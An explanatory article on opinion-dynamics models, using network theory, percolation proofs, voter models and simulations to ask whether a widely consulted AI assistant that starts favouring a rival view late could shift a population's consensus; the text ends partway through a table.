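# Whether a highly connected AI assistant can tip a population's consensus when it starts late

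## The question and the network models behind it

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's views change as they influence one another. Its models usually treat a population as a network, with people as nodes and links between those who are in contact. A rule determines how each person responds to a contact's view. Researchers then use proofs or simulations to find which view the population ends up with.

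One view, A, is already spreading through a population when an AI assistant that a large part of the population consults begins to favour a rival view, B. The question is whether the population ends up with B. Consensus on B here means that every node holds it, and a majority for B means that more than half do. The literature uses "consensus" more loosely. *The Emergence of Consensus* (Baronchelli, 2017), for example, counts agreement among most of a population as global consensus.

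The idea that a highly connected latecomer can win comes from work on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind currencies such as Bitcoin. In *Consensus formation on heterogeneous networks*, Fadda, He and colleagues (2021) simulated races between two competing batches of ledger entries and found that central nodes could sometimes win despite starting later. Their nodes are computers that accept an entry by protocol, without having to be convinced. Evidence on whether the result carries over to people comes from proofs and simulations under other rules, models with an AI system among the nodes, experiments with people in networks, experiments on how far a conversation with an AI moves opinions, and observations of real networks and of assistants in use.

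### Nodes, links and hubs

A node's degree is the number of its direct contacts, and a hub is a node whose degree is far above the average. If every pair of people were equally likely to be linked, most degrees would be close to the average and there would be almost no hubs. A scale-free network has hubs because its degrees follow a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree above x falls as x to the power −(τ−1). Here τ is the degree exponent, in the notation of *The winner takes it all* (Deijfen and van der Hofstad, 2013). With τ = 3, nodes with more than 100 contacts are a hundredth as common as nodes with more than 10. With τ = 2.5 they are about a thirtieth as common, so a smaller τ means larger hubs. Most reported estimates of τ for real networks of all kinds lie between 2 and 3, according to *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024), but this does not establish how well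 social networks fit the pattern.

The best-known account of how hubs arise is the growth rule Barabási and Albert proposed in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999). Nodes join one at a time, and each newcomer links to existing nodes with a probability proportional to their degree. Suppose Ana knows Ben, Carla and Dev, who know only her. The four degrees are 3, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 6, so a newcomer who makes one link picks Ana with probability 3/6 and Ben with probability 1/6. If the newcomer picks Ben, his degree rises to 2 and the sum to 8, so the probability that the next newcomer picks him rises from 1/6 to 1/4.

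Over time, this gives older nodes more contacts. If each newcomer makes m links, a node that joined at step s has about m√(t/s) contacts by step t. It therefore has more than k contacts only if it joined before step m²t/k², and the share of nodes that did so is m²/k². Since this share falls as 1/k², the share with exactly k contacts falls as 1/k³, which gives τ = 3 whatever the value of m. *The structure and function of complex networks* reviews an exact solution with the same exponent and traces the mechanism to earlier work by Price on citations.

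An AI assistant does not fit this network model well. In a grown network of a million nodes with four links per newcomer, the formula gives the first node about 4,000 contacts, or 0.4 per cent of the population. An assistant consulted by one person in ten would have 100,000 contacts despite arriving late. Its links also differ because the user takes in its answer, but it need not adopt the user's view. Baronchelli classes broadcasting, where one source reaches many people, as a centralised route to consensus, separate from agreement that emerges among peers. An assistant shares features of both because it answers people one at a time, as a friend would, but its developer can change what it favours for everyone at once.

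### Four rules for taking up a view

Much depends on how a person responds to the views they receive. Suppose three of Mara's five contacts hold A and two hold B.

Under the first-arrival rule, Mara takes the first view that reaches her and keeps it, even if most of her contacts hold the other view. Deijfen and van der Hofstad describe this as two infections, each of which makes a node immune to the other. Mara's contacts affect only the odds of which view arrives first. If she has no view yet and each of her five contacts is equally likely to reach her first, she ends up with A with probability 3/5, because three of them hold A. If B travels twice as fast along each link, its chance rises from 2/5 to 4/7.

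Under the copying rule, or voter model, Mara repeatedly picks one contact at random and adopts that contact's view. Each time, she takes A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. These are the same odds as in the even race above, but here she can switch again later. As long as her contacts keep their current views, she will go back and forth, holding B about two-fifths of the time.

Under the majority rule, Mara adopts the view that most of her contacts hold. Three of them hold A and two hold B, so she always adopts A. If one A-holder switched to B, she would always switch too. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with some noise, in which she goes against the majority with a small fixed probability.

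The threshold rule treats the two views unequally. Mara starts with A and adopts B once a set fraction of her contacts hold it. In the original model, from *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002), she never switches back to A. With two of her five contacts (40 per cent) holding B, she adopts it if her threshold is 0.4 and stays with A if it is 0.5. Watts lets thresholds differ between people, so two people with identical contacts can end up with different views.

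If Mara, who currently holds A, starts consulting an assistant that favours B, we can count the assistant as her sixth contact. Watts's model allows this because a node's "neighbours" are the incoming signals that bear on its decision.

| Rule | Five contacts (three A, two B) | With the assistant as a sixth contact, for B |
|---|---|---|
| First arrival | Keeps A | Keeps A |
| Copying | Adopts B with probability 2/5 at each update | Adopts B with probability 1/2 at each update |
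| Majority | Keeps A | Tie: a coin flip in some models, A in models that favour the status quo |
| Threshold of 0.5 | Keeps A | Adopts B for good |

The assistant's other contacts don't affect this calculation. A high degree places the assistant in many people's neighbourhoods but gives it no extra weight in any of them. Whether people give an assistant more weight than a friend is a separate, empirical question. An influence weight w can represent the difference as the number of ordinary contacts that one source counts for. B's share of Mara's signals is then (2 + w)/(5 + w), so any w above 1 gives B the majority. Mara is an easy case because two of her five other contacts already hold B. For someone with twenty other contacts who all hold A, w would have to exceed 20. Watts makes the related point that each signal counts for less as a person receives more of them.

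Baronchelli's distinction between simple and complex contagion helps to group the four rules. In simple contagion one exposure can be enough, as it is under first arrival and copying. Complex contagion takes several exposures, typically from different sources, as is usually the case under the majority and threshold rules. A hub is very good at supplying one exposure to many people but much worse at supplying the second and third, because repeated answers from one assistant still come from a single source.

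### Three meanings of "late"

In simulations of races, lateness is usually measured in steps, where one step carries a view from a node to its direct contacts. A delay of only a few steps can let the first view reach most of the population. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone has ten contacts and no two people's contacts overlap. Starting from one person, view A has 11 holders after one step, 101 after two, 911 after three and 8,201 after four. In a population of 10,000, a rival that starts two steps late faces a view that 1 per cent of people already hold, and a rival that starts four steps late faces one that 82 per cent hold.

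The share of people who already hold the established view is therefore a second measure of lateness. It is the more practical measure for political or moral views, because researchers can estimate the share with a survey but cannot count the transmission steps since such a view began to spread.

The third measure is how firmly people hold their view. *Slower is faster* (2009) adds inertia to the copying rule by multiplying the usual probability of switching by (1 − ν), where ν grows once a person has held on to a view. Mara's chance of adopting B from her five contacts, 2/5 under plain copying, falls to 1/5 with ν = 0.5 and to 1/25 with ν = 0.9. Plain copying is the case ν = 0. The first-arrival rule amounts to ν = 1 from the first contact onwards, so a person never switches after that.

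However, *Slower is faster* reports that inertia can also bring about consensus much sooner. *Aging in some opinion formation models* (2023), which calls the same hardening "aging", finds that an intermediate rate of hardening is best for consensus. Both results concern whether and how fast people agree, not which view they agree on.

An assistant could be late in one sense but not in the others. When people ask an assistant about news the same afternoon it breaks, a first interpretation may be a few steps ahead but have few holders, none of them very attached to it. On a question that a society settled decades ago, the assistant would be late in all three senses. A simulation in which the late view wins after a delay of one or two steps is therefore far more relevant to breaking news than to long-settled questions.

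### Receiving a view and adopting it

All four rules give a person a single state, "holds A" or "holds B". That state combines being reached by a view, understanding it, being persuaded of it, and passing it on, though some of these can happen without the others. Combining them matters little for computers in a blockchain network, which accept and forward the first valid new entry to arrive, but it is a strong assumption about people. Starnini and colleagues write that spreading opinions "requires not only informing people, but also persuading them".

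Some models separate awareness from the stages that follow it. In *Influence Networks* (2024), a person starts out unaware of an issue, becomes undecided on hearing of it, and only later supports or rejects it. Anyone who knows of the issue can pass on the news, so even people who reject it can help to make it known. *Impact of the Interaction Network on the Dynamics of Word-of-Mouth* (2020) distinguishes knowing that an innovation exists from knowing enough to use it properly. Curious people who have heard of it try to learn how to use it, and some of those who learn start to promote it. Many conversations with an assistant probably belong to this searching stage, because the user has already heard of something and wants to understand it.

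Data from real networks show the same gaps. *Social Influence in the Concurrent Diffusion of Information and Behaviors* (2015) compared Twitter users who passed on information about a behaviour with those who adopted the behaviour. Users passed on the information more readily than they adopted the behaviour when the number of already active contacts was the same. Each additional active contact raised both rates by less than the one before, and the increases shrank faster for the behaviour.

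*The Diffusion of Microfinance* (Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2013) most clearly separates hearing about something from adopting it. It studied the arrival of a small-loans programme in 43 villages in southern India. Before the lender came, the researchers had mapped who visited, advised and borrowed from whom. The lender then briefed local leaders, such as teachers and shopkeepers, and relied on them to spread the word. The researchers fitted a model in which informed households tell their neighbours about the programme with one probability if they have joined and another if they have not. Each newly informed household decides once whether to join.

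Households that joined were about seven times as likely to pass on the news as those that declined. But far more households declined, and the news they passed on still accounted for about a third of eventual participation. Once a household knew of the loans, its decision did not depend significantly on how many of the neighbours who told it had joined, so the researchers found no sign that a neighbour's joining acted as an endorsement.

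A household can judge a loan by its own needs, and the estimates come from observation rather than an experiment, so friends may well count for more in matters of opinion. But the villages do show that a hub has an advantage in spreading news. Participation was higher where the first-informed leaders were better placed to do this, because most people there had not yet heard of the loans. An assistant that favours B when everybody already knows both A and B lacks this advantage, so its many contacts help only as far as its answers persuade people.

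## Races in which people keep the first view that reaches them

Under the first-arrival rule, undecided people adopt whichever view reaches them first without needing persuasion, but people who already hold A never switch to B. Because B starts late, it can win only by reaching undecided people before A does, so the outcome depends on how much time a good position in the network saves.

### The blockchain simulation

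In Fadda and colleagues' model, each node is a miner, a computer that competes to add the next batch of entries (a block) to a shared ledger. Every miner keeps its own copy of the ledger and, at each step, receives the blocks its direct contacts hold. It accepts a block that makes the ledger longer than its own copy and ignores one that belongs to a shorter ledger. When two acceptable blocks arrive in the same step, the miner takes the one more of its contacts hold, or picks at random if they tie.

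Two blocks compete when two miners finish at almost the same moment. Bitcoin's miners complete a block about every ten minutes, and in 2015 a block took a median of 8.7 seconds to spread. Fadda and colleagues estimate from these figures that a rival block appears within 8.7 seconds about 1.45 per cent of the time. *An Empirical Analysis of Blockchain Forks in Bitcoin*, by Neudecker and Hartenstein, compared the publication times of competing blocks in the real network. According to Fadda and colleagues, it found that the earlier block's chance of entering the main ledger rises linearly with its lead.

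The simulated networks were of three types, each with 1,000 nodes that had eight contacts on average. In the first, every pair of nodes was equally likely to be linked. The second had four communities of equal size, and each node had about five links within its own community and about one to each of the other three. The third followed the Barabási–Albert growth rule and so had hubs.

Fadda and colleagues measured a node's position by its closeness centrality, the reciprocal of the sum of its distances to all other nodes. A node scores high if it can reach the others in few steps. They ranked the nodes by this score and raced nodes from each level of the ranking 100 times each against randomly chosen rivals. The chosen node started either at the same time as its rival or one, two or three steps later. They averaged the results over ten networks of each type.

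When the views started spreading at the same time, nodes in the middle of the ranking won about half their races and the most central nodes won more. A one-step delay sharply reduced the chance of winning, though it stayed well above zero for some nodes in the Barabási–Albert networks, which the authors attribute to the wide spread of closeness scores there. With a three-step delay, no node won in any type of network, whatever its rank.

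According to the paper's abstract, central nodes in scale-free networks can win even if they start "significantly later" than peripheral ones. In the simulation, "significantly later" means one or two steps. That is a large part of the race, since a block needs about four steps to cross the network by the paper's estimate. A reader thinking of political opinions may well picture a delay of months or years, but nothing in the results supports that.

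In the networks with communities, some of the most successful nodes had few contacts but were near the boundary between two communities, so their block spread through both at once. Being close to everyone is therefore a separate advantage from having many contacts. A widely used assistant would have both advantages if its users came from every community.

A block wins one of Fadda and colleagues' races when every node holds it, but the first-arrival rule alone would leave the network split, because no node would ever give up the block it accepted first. A blockchain can resolve the split because miners keep adding blocks, and a miner drops its version of the ledger when a longer one arrives. People have no such tie-breaker, so if they keep the first view they receive, a late view can at best win a majority.

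### Why one step is affordable and two are not

A rough count explains the sharp drop. In a Barabási–Albert network of this size, each newcomer makes four links, so the formula for a node's growth gives the oldest node about 4√1,000, or roughly 125, contacts. A typical node has about six contacts, which under the growth rule have an average of about 16 contacts each. After allowing for overlaps, a view that starts from a typical node has about 85 holders after two steps.

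The table compares this view, A, with view B, which starts from the largest hub. Each figure is an estimate of how many nodes the view would hold if it had no rival.

| Steps since A started | A, from a typical node | B, from the largest hub, one step late | B, from the largest hub, two steps late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | not started | not started |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | not started |
| 2 | 85 | 125 | 1 |
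| 3 | 650 | 700 | 125 |

The estimate of 650 fits the closeness scores that Fadda and colleagues report, which imply an average distance of about 3.2 steps between two nodes.

A hub that starts one step late is level with A or slightly ahead by the second step. A hub that starts two steps late has about 125 holders when A could have 650. Roughly 70 per cent of the network lies within two steps of the largest hub, so with a two-step delay A would often have reached the hub before it could start. After three steps, A would almost always have reached it. Any wins with a two-step delay must therefore come mainly from races against unusually badly placed rivals.

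Even the one-step result requires an unusually well-connected node. A late starter needs at least 85 contacts to draw level with a typical rival at the second step, and only two or three of the thousand nodes have that many.

### Proofs for very large networks

A network of 1,000 nodes is small. Mathematicians have studied the same kind of race, which they call competing first-passage percolation, in networks that grow without limit. Most of their results concern a network in which each node draws its degree from a given distribution and links to random partners. The two views start from randomly chosen nodes. When the degrees follow a power law with exponent τ between 2 and 3, the largest hubs have so many contacts that nearly all of them are linked to one another.

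Van der Hofstad and Komjáthy (2015), in *Fixed speed competition on the configuration model with infinite variance degrees*, let both views cross one link per step. Their result depends on how fast the neighbourhood of each starting node grows. If a step reaches Z new nodes, the best connected of them has about Z to the power 1/(τ−2) further contacts, which account for much of the next step's growth. With τ = 2.5, the power is 2, so the number of newly reached nodes is roughly squared at every step, for example from 10 to 100 to 10,000.

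Squaring a number doubles its logarithm. More generally, the logarithm of Z_k grows by a factor of 1/(τ−2) per step, and multiplying it by (τ−2)^k cancels that growth. What remains is a number that differs from one starting node to another:

Y = the limit of (τ−2)^k × log Z_k as k increases.

A larger Y means a better starting position. Van der Hofstad and Komjáthy prove that if the smaller Y is at most τ−2 times the larger, the view with the larger Y takes all but a vanishing share of the network. If the two values are closer than that, both views keep a positive share. The factor τ−2 corresponds to exactly one step of growth, so a view loses almost everything if it is at least one step behind.

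In the proof, a view wins by first spreading through nodes of higher and higher degree until it reaches the hubs. The largest hubs are all linked to one another, so the first view to arrive takes the rest of them in the next step, then spreads from them to nodes with fewer contacts. If both views arrive in the same step, coin flips divide the hubs between them, and both views spread from there to everybody else.

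In the limit of large networks, speed matters more than starting position. In a companion paper of the same title, Baroni, van der Hofstad and Komjáthy (2014) let one view cross each link faster than the other. Nearly everyone ends up with the faster view, whatever the randomly drawn starting positions. A good position saves a limited number of steps, while the slower view's delay grows with each link it crosses.

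This theorem needs care when applied to real populations, because a view takes so few steps to reach the hubs. The main term in the formula for the number of steps is log log n divided by |log(τ−2)|, with natural logarithms. For a billion nodes and τ = 2.5, this is about 4.4. A view that takes 10 per cent longer to cross each link would fall less than half a step behind by the time it reached the hubs, and a better starting position could easily make up for that.

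The time a view takes to pass from one person to another usually varies, and this randomness changes the result. In the model of Deijfen and van der Hofstad, a view crosses some links much faster than others. A hub with thousands of links has a few that a view crosses almost at once, and these often lead to other hubs, so the spread keeps accelerating. The view reaches the largest hubs within a time that stays bounded however large the network is. The first view to reach them spreads to all but a finite number of nodes. The slower view can win, because luck in the first few crossings can outweigh a difference in average speed.

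Deijfen and van der Hofstad also calculate that when both views start from many nodes, having *a* times as many as the rival has the same effect as spreading *a*^(3−τ) times as fast. With τ = 2.5, having four times as many starting nodes has the same effect as doubling the speed. Van der Hofstad and Komjáthy note that starting from a hub is essentially the same as starting from many nodes, because the number of links available at the start is what matters. A hub therefore has an advantage in this setting, but the advantage grows much more slowly than the hub's degree.

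Van der Hofstad (2023), in *Universal 'winner-takes-it-all' phenomenon in scale-free random graphs*, extended the result to a broad class of random crossing times and described how the winning view spreads from the hubs to the rest of the population. The share of nodes that hold the winning view at time t after it reaches the hubs equals the probability that a view starting from a random node would reach the hubs within t. Spreading from the hubs to a typical node therefore takes about as long as spreading from a typical node to the hubs. A view that starts after A has reached the hubs has only that much time before nearly everyone holds A.

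In these proofs, two views can share a population that has very large hubs if they spread at equal fixed speeds, but not if they have the random crossing times just described. Van der Hofstad's proof rules out sharing if at least one view spreads explosively, which means that it can reach an unlimited number of nodes within a bounded time. If every crossing takes at least some minimum time, the spread cannot be explosive, and van der Hofstad and Komjáthy expect the faster view to win, as it does with fixed speeds. They describe the case in between, where crossings can be arbitrarily short but the spread is still not explosive, as not yet understood. A celebrity's posts, which can reach followers within seconds, are closer to explosive spread than conversations between friends, which have to wait until the friends meet.

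### Head starts in networks without large hubs

Without hubs, an early lead is much harder to overcome. Antunović, Dekel and colleagues (2011), in *Competing first passage percolation on random regular graphs*, studied networks in which everyone has the same number of contacts and one view can start first. Suppose view A has reached the square root of the population, or 1,000 people in a million, when view B starts from a single person. If both spread equally fast, the number of people B ends up with also grows only as the square root of the population, which in a million is on the order of a thousand people, or 0.1 per cent. To win, B would have to spread more than twice as fast as A.

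*Competing first passage percolation on random graphs with finite variance degrees* (Ahlberg, Deijfen and Janson, 2017) covers networks with unequal but less extreme degrees, including power laws with τ above 3. If two views start together and spread equally fast, both keep a positive share. If one is faster, it takes nearly the whole network. The paper leaves open whether a slower view could keep a positive share by starting from a node of very high degree, so it does not settle the case of a hub that starts late either.

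Geography can protect a latecomer better than a hub does. Antunović and colleagues compared their networks with a grid, where each node links only to its immediate neighbours. A spread faster and already held a fixed share of the grid when B started from a single node, yet B still ended up with a positive share of the whole grid. A has to spread through all the nodes in between to reach distant ones, which gives B time to fill the area around it. But a positive share can be far less than half, and real social networks have long-distance links that let A reach distant nodes sooner.

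### What a delay costs in contacts

None of these theorems covers a hub that deliberately starts late, because they all choose the starting nodes at random or, when there are several, without regard to degree. Van der Hofstad and Komjáthy list the case where a view starts from very large hubs as an open problem. They conjecture that even a slower view could take over almost all nodes if it first occupied every node with degree above n^((τ−2)/(τ−1)). In a population of a billion with τ = 2.5, these are the nodes with more than about 1,000 contacts.

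Their quantity Y nevertheless allows an estimate of what a delay costs. The following calculation is an inference from the theorem and not part of it. A view that starts k steps late is always k steps behind in its growth, which has the same effect as multiplying its Y by (τ−2)^k. Starting from a node of high degree d makes Y roughly proportional to log d. If A starts from a node with degree d_A, B is level with it when

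(τ−2)^k × log d_B = log d_A.

With τ = 2.5, each step of delay squares the degree that B needs. In a power-law network of n nodes, the largest hub normally has a degree near n^(1/(τ−1)), which is about one million for a billion nodes. The table assumes that A started from someone with ten contacts.

| Delay of B | Degree B needs to be level with A | Likely result for B if it starts from a hub with a million contacts |
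|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Nearly everyone |
| One step | 100 | Nearly everyone |
| Two steps | 10,000 | A share, with A also keeping one |
| Three steps | 100 million | Almost nobody, because A has probably reached the hub already |

The results in the last column follow from the factor τ−2, which is one half here. With a delay of one step, the hub's adjusted score is 3 (half of log₁₀ 1,000,000) and A's is 1 (log₁₀ 10). A's score is less than half the hub's, so A loses almost everything. With a delay of two steps, the hub's score is 1.5 and A's is 1, which is close enough for both views to survive. At the third step, A reaches about 10,000 new people. About one link in every few thousand leads to the largest hub, so A probably reaches it at this step.

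A smaller τ means larger hubs, but it also increases the degree needed to make up for each step of delay. With τ = 2.2, each step multiplies the logarithm of that degree by five, so starting one step late requires a degree of 100,000. Starting two steps late would require 10^25, more connections than any population could provide.

As τ approaches 3, the formula overestimates the delay B can overcome. With τ = 2.8, it implies that 37 contacts are enough to make up for a delay of two steps. But if A's ten initial contacts each had five further contacts, and each of those had five more, A would reach 250 new people in its third step. The formula leaves out this multiplication, which accounts for most of the spread when hubs are moderate. In that case, the direct count for the Barabási–Albert network, where τ = 3, is a better guide, and it puts the longest delay B can overcome between one and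 two steps.

### An assistant with a link to most people

If a tenth of a billion people consult an assistant, it has 100 million contacts, which is enough by the formula to be level with A even after a three-step delay. At that size, however, it makes more sense to count people directly. The assistant can reach all its users in one step, so the outcome depends on how many of them are still undecided when it starts and how quickly A is reaching the rest.

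In the earlier example, everyone in a population of 10,000 has ten contacts that don't overlap, and A starts from one person. Suppose 6,000 people, spread evenly through the population, use an assistant that brings B to all of them in one step. If A and B reach someone in the same step, a coin flip decides which view that person keeps. People whom neither view has reached after the assistant's step get one later through their contacts.

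| Delay of B | Undecided when B starts | B's estimated final share |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 99.9% | 99% |
| Two steps | 99% | 90% |
| Three steps | 91% | 35% |
| Four steps | 18% | 5% |

Nobody switches, so B's final share can never exceed the share who are undecided when it starts. It can also fall far below this maximum. In the third row, A holds only 9 per cent of the population when B starts, but A's next step would reach most of the rest, so B would end up with only about 54 per cent even if everyone used the assistant.

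The result depends heavily on the length of a step. If the assistant reached all its users before A could spread another step, B would still get about 55 per cent immediately after a delay of three steps (60 per cent of the 91 per cent who were undecided). A push notification might be that fast. But most assistants answer only when someone asks, and a person who asks about an event has often just heard about it from somebody else. If they heard A's interpretation, then under the first-arrival rule they already hold A when they type the question. The table therefore overstates B's share unless people turn to the assistant before they hear from anyone else.

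Ahlberg and colleagues' proof shows how the two views divide the people neither has reached. Call a link open if it leads from someone who holds a view and has not yet tried to pass it along that link. Suppose there are S open links and B has a fraction M of them. If both views spread at the same speed, the next person to take a view takes B with probability M. If that person has d contacts, one open link closes and d−1 open, so the total rises by d−2. B's expected number of open links becomes M × S + M × (d−2), which is still a fraction M of the new total, so B's expected share stays the same as the race goes on.

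This is why the assistant's first step has such a lasting effect. After a delay of two steps, B would have about nine-tenths of the open links once the assistant's users had adopted it, and would then win about nine-tenths of the remaining people. Antunović and colleagues prove a similar result for networks where everyone has the same number of links. If both views start with many links, the undecided divide in proportion to each view's starting links. They add that the rule fails for specially chosen starting positions. If B held every node bordering A's group, A could not spread, and everyone else would end up with B even if A had almost as many holders. An assistant with users in every circle of friends could partly block A, but only if its users included most of the people around A's early holders.

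In the model, only people who have heard nothing yet are open to B. They are common in the first hours of a news story and perhaps among children, but rare in most long-established political or moral disputes, so the first-arrival rule leaves B with hardly anyone to win there. Many people who tell pollsters they are undecided are not in this group, because they have heard both sides. The model has no place for a person who has heard a view without adopting it.

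Keeping the first view for ever is an extreme assumption, and research on false rumours relaxes it. Budak, Agrawal and El Abbadi, in *Limiting the Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks*, studied how to limit a harmful campaign spreading from one node by starting a second campaign against it. In *Misinformation Mitigation under Differential Propagation Rates and Temporal Penalties* (2022), a true message that arrives after a false one can still have an effect, but the effect shrinks as the delay grows. The model assumes this decline and does not derive it from measurements of how people respond to corrections.

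Letting people change their minds even briefly after taking a view would help a late view a good deal. In the population of 10,000, 911 people hold A after three steps, and 810 of them received it in the latest step. If people stayed open to a rival for one step after taking a view, B could compete for almost 99 per cent of the population at that point instead of 91 per cent. This would not help against an old view, because most of its holders took it long ago. To win them over, B needs a rule that lets people switch at any time, such as the majority or copying rule.

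### When people also hear from advertising

So far a view has had only one way to travel, from contact to contact. Rossman and Fisher (2021), in *Network hubs cease to be influential in the presence of low levels of advertising*, added a second. In their simulation, a person who has not yet adopted an innovation does so at each tick of the clock with probability

α + β × (the share of the person's contacts who have adopted).

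The constant α represents advertising, mass media, internet search and other sources outside the network, while β represents the influence of contacts. Nobody gives up the innovation after adopting it. The simulation contains no rival, so it measures how fast one view spreads, not which of two would win. Speed is still relevant to a race under the first-arrival rule, because it is the only advantage a hub has there.

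Rossman and Fisher started the innovation either from a random person or from the person with the highest betweenness, which measures how many of the shortest paths between other people run through someone. They used artificial networks, including Barabási–Albert networks with 1,000 nodes, and three real ones: emails of the US Democratic National Committee, emails of the energy company Enron, and retweets and mentions among some 530,000 Twitter accounts. Without advertising, starting from the most central person in the Barabási–Albert networks brought the innovation to half the population more than twice as fast as starting from a random person. In the email networks, it was about ten times as fast. In a small-world network, where people have much more equal numbers of connections, starting from the most central person made hardly any difference.

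The central person's advantage fell steeply in every network once α rose above zero. Rossman and Fisher express α as a percentage of the level at which the innovation reaches everyone within 100 ticks in half of the runs. The drop appeared at the lowest non-zero level they tested, 0.26 per cent, and the advantage had almost vanished at about 3 per cent. They report the same pattern when they choose the central person by closeness, the measure that Fadda and colleagues used.

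Advertising has more effect at these levels than you might expect from the percentages. For advertising alone to reach all 1,000 people within 100 ticks in half of the runs, each person must have about a 7 per cent chance of adopting per tick. At 0.26 per cent of that level, advertising still creates a new adopter every five or six ticks at the beginning. At 3 per cent, it creates about two per tick. Each new adopter starts another local spread, and after a few of these, where the first spread began no longer matters much. This is why Rossman and Fisher compare advertising to adding seeds.

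This limits the advantage of a celebrity or any other natural hub, because few real opinions spread only from person to person. An assistant that brings B to many people at once resembles the advertising in this model more than the central person. It could therefore cancel the advantage that A gained by starting from a well-placed individual. But an established view usually has outside sources of its own, such as newspapers, schools and search engines. B then competes with several broadcasters that began earlier, and the assistant's reach helps only among people those broadcasters have not yet reached.

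## Models in which people follow the majority or copy a contact

If people can change their minds at any time, a late view can also spread to people who already hold the established one. Under the copying rule, even a single holder of the late view has some chance of converting everyone, and that chance is higher if the holder has many contacts. Under the majority rule, a view that starts far behind usually disappears within a few rounds, unless people give its source extra weight.

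### What copying keeps constant

Under the copying rule, people update their opinions one at a time, in random order. A hub has more influence than others because many people may copy it, while it updates no more often than anyone else. Sood, Antal and Redner (2007) calculated exactly how much more influence it has in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks*.

Nora holds B and has ten contacts. One of them is Sam, who holds A and has two contacts. In a population of N, Sam and Nora each have a 1/N chance of being next to update. If Sam is next, he copies Nora with probability 1/2. If Nora is next, she copies Sam with probability 1/10. Across this link, a switch to B is therefore five times as likely as a switch to A.

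Support for each view can also be measured by the total degree, or number of contacts, of its holders. Sam's switch to B would add his 2 contacts to B's total, while Nora's switch away would remove her 10. Sam switches with probability 1/(2N) and Nora with probability 1/(10N), so B's expected gain is 2 × 1/(2N) = 1/N and its expected loss is 10 × 1/(10N) = 1/N. The gain and loss cancel on every link, whatever the degrees, so B's share of all degrees, known as its degree-weighted share, stays constant on average.

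In a finite connected network, copying eventually produces a consensus, at which point B's weighted share is either 1 or 0. For the average to stay constant, the probability of a consensus on B must equal B's weighted share at the start. A lone dissenter of degree k therefore wins with probability

k / (N × average degree).

With 1,000 nodes and an average degree of 8, the degrees sum to 8,000. A hub with 126 contacts, about the largest in a Barabási–Albert network of this size, wins with probability 126/8,000, or 1.6 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for a node with eight contacts. The hub therefore still loses to an established consensus more than 98 times in 100. Di Vece and Corberi (2019), in *Emergence of correlations in highly biased Consensus Models in seed initial configuration*, simulated the process on a scale-free network of 100 nodes and found that the formula was accurate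 to within 0.5 per cent.

The hub usually loses because it also copies its contacts. In the time everyone takes to update once on average, it converts about 16 of its 126 contacts to B, and some of those soon switch back. When the hub updates, nearly all its contacts still hold A, so it almost always copies one of them and switches to A.

A group of hubs can shift opinion more than a single hub. Wu and Huberman (2004), in *Social Structure and Opinion Formation*, simulated 10,000 people in a scale-free network with τ = 2.7. They gave 70 per cent of people one view at random and then switched the 100 best-connected people to the rival view. Fewer than 1 per cent of people changed view, but the established view's share, weighted by number of connections, fell from 70 to about 55 per cent. After about ten updates per person, its average share of the population had also fallen to 55 per cent.

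So the established view kept a majority on average, even after losing all of the top 1 per cent. The size of the drop implies that those 100 people held about 21 per cent of all links. Converting them would have made the late view more likely to win only if the established view had started with less than about 64 per cent of the population.

Consensus can take a very long time. In the runs Wu and Huberman plot, both views were still present after an average of 100 updates per person. In a large population, the weighted share is therefore more useful for forecasting how many people will hold a view than for estimating the probability that everyone will.

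### An assistant as one of the contacts people copy

Suppose each of N people has eight human contacts and also consults the same assistant, which starts with B while everyone else holds A. Each person has nine contacts and the assistant has N, so the assistant accounts for N of the total degree of 10N, and B wins with probability 1/10. If only a tenth of the population used the assistant, the probability would be about 1.2 per cent. The assistant's high degree has a limited effect because it is only one of the nine contacts each user might copy.

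People may also give some contacts more weight than others. *Voter Model with Arbitrary Degree Dependence* (Fotouhi and Rabbat, 2013) lets the chance of copying a contact depend on that contact's degree. The average that stays constant then weights each node by its degree times its influence. By the same reasoning, if the assistant above has influence weight w and each person has a weight of 1, B wins with probability exactly w/(8 + 2w). This is one third for w = 8 and never exceeds one half, however large w becomes.

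Sood and colleagues found the same limit of one half in a star network, where a central hub is everyone else's only contact. If the hub alone holds B, B wins half the time, because the hub copies its contacts as readily as they copy it. Fotouhi and Rabbat considered this unrealistic for an opinion leader. In their extended model, people also count their own current view, and B's chance of winning rises above one half if people with more contacts have more influence.

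*Reality Inspired Voter Models* (Redner, 2018) covers a version in which people differ in how readily they switch. This is relevant because an assistant does not adopt a random user's view each time it answers. Someone who switches a tenth as readily as others counts ten times as much in the average that stays constant. If the assistant in the example has a weight of 1 but switches a tenth as readily as its users, B's chance rises from 10 to 53 per cent. If the users instead switch a tenth as readily as the assistant, B's chance falls from 10 to about 1 per cent. An assistant that never switches is a committed agent, and its view cannot die out.

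The model is therefore very sensitive to an assumption unrelated to the network. Redner also warns that researchers have not calibrated these models on real social data and calls them "instructive theoretical games".

The effect of having many contacts also depends on who starts the exchange. Sood and colleagues compared copying with a process in which a randomly chosen node imposes its view on a random contact. In the second process, a lone dissenter's chance of winning is inversely proportional to its number of contacts. In a Barabási–Albert network of 1,000 nodes, the chance for a hub with 126 contacts falls from 1.6 per cent under copying to about 1 in 22,000 under imposing. *Evolutionary dynamics on degree-heterogeneous graphs*, an earlier paper on the same two processes, explains why. When people ask for views, a well-connected person is likely to be asked before asking anyone else,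 but when people push their views, a contact is likely to convert the well-connected person before that person converts anyone.

Users start most conversations with an assistant by asking a question, which fits the copying rule. In the other process, highly connected nodes are at a disadvantage partly because each node can reach only one contact at a time, a limit that does not apply to software.

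### When people slightly prefer the late view

So far neither view has been more attractive than the other. If people switch to B a little more readily than to A, a lone hub's prospects improve greatly. Let s be this relative advantage, so that s = 0.01 means about 1 per cent more readily. For small s, Sood and colleagues' theory, in the form that Di Vece and Corberi tested, gives B a winning probability of

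(1 − e^(−snω)) / (1 − e^(−sn)).

Here ω is B's weighted share at the start, and n is the population size multiplied by the squared average degree and divided by the average squared degree. Hubs make n smaller than the real population. In a Barabási–Albert network of 1,000 nodes it is roughly 500, which gives these estimates:

| Advantage of B (s) | B starts from a hub with 126 contacts | B starts from a node with 8 contacts |
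|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 0.1% |
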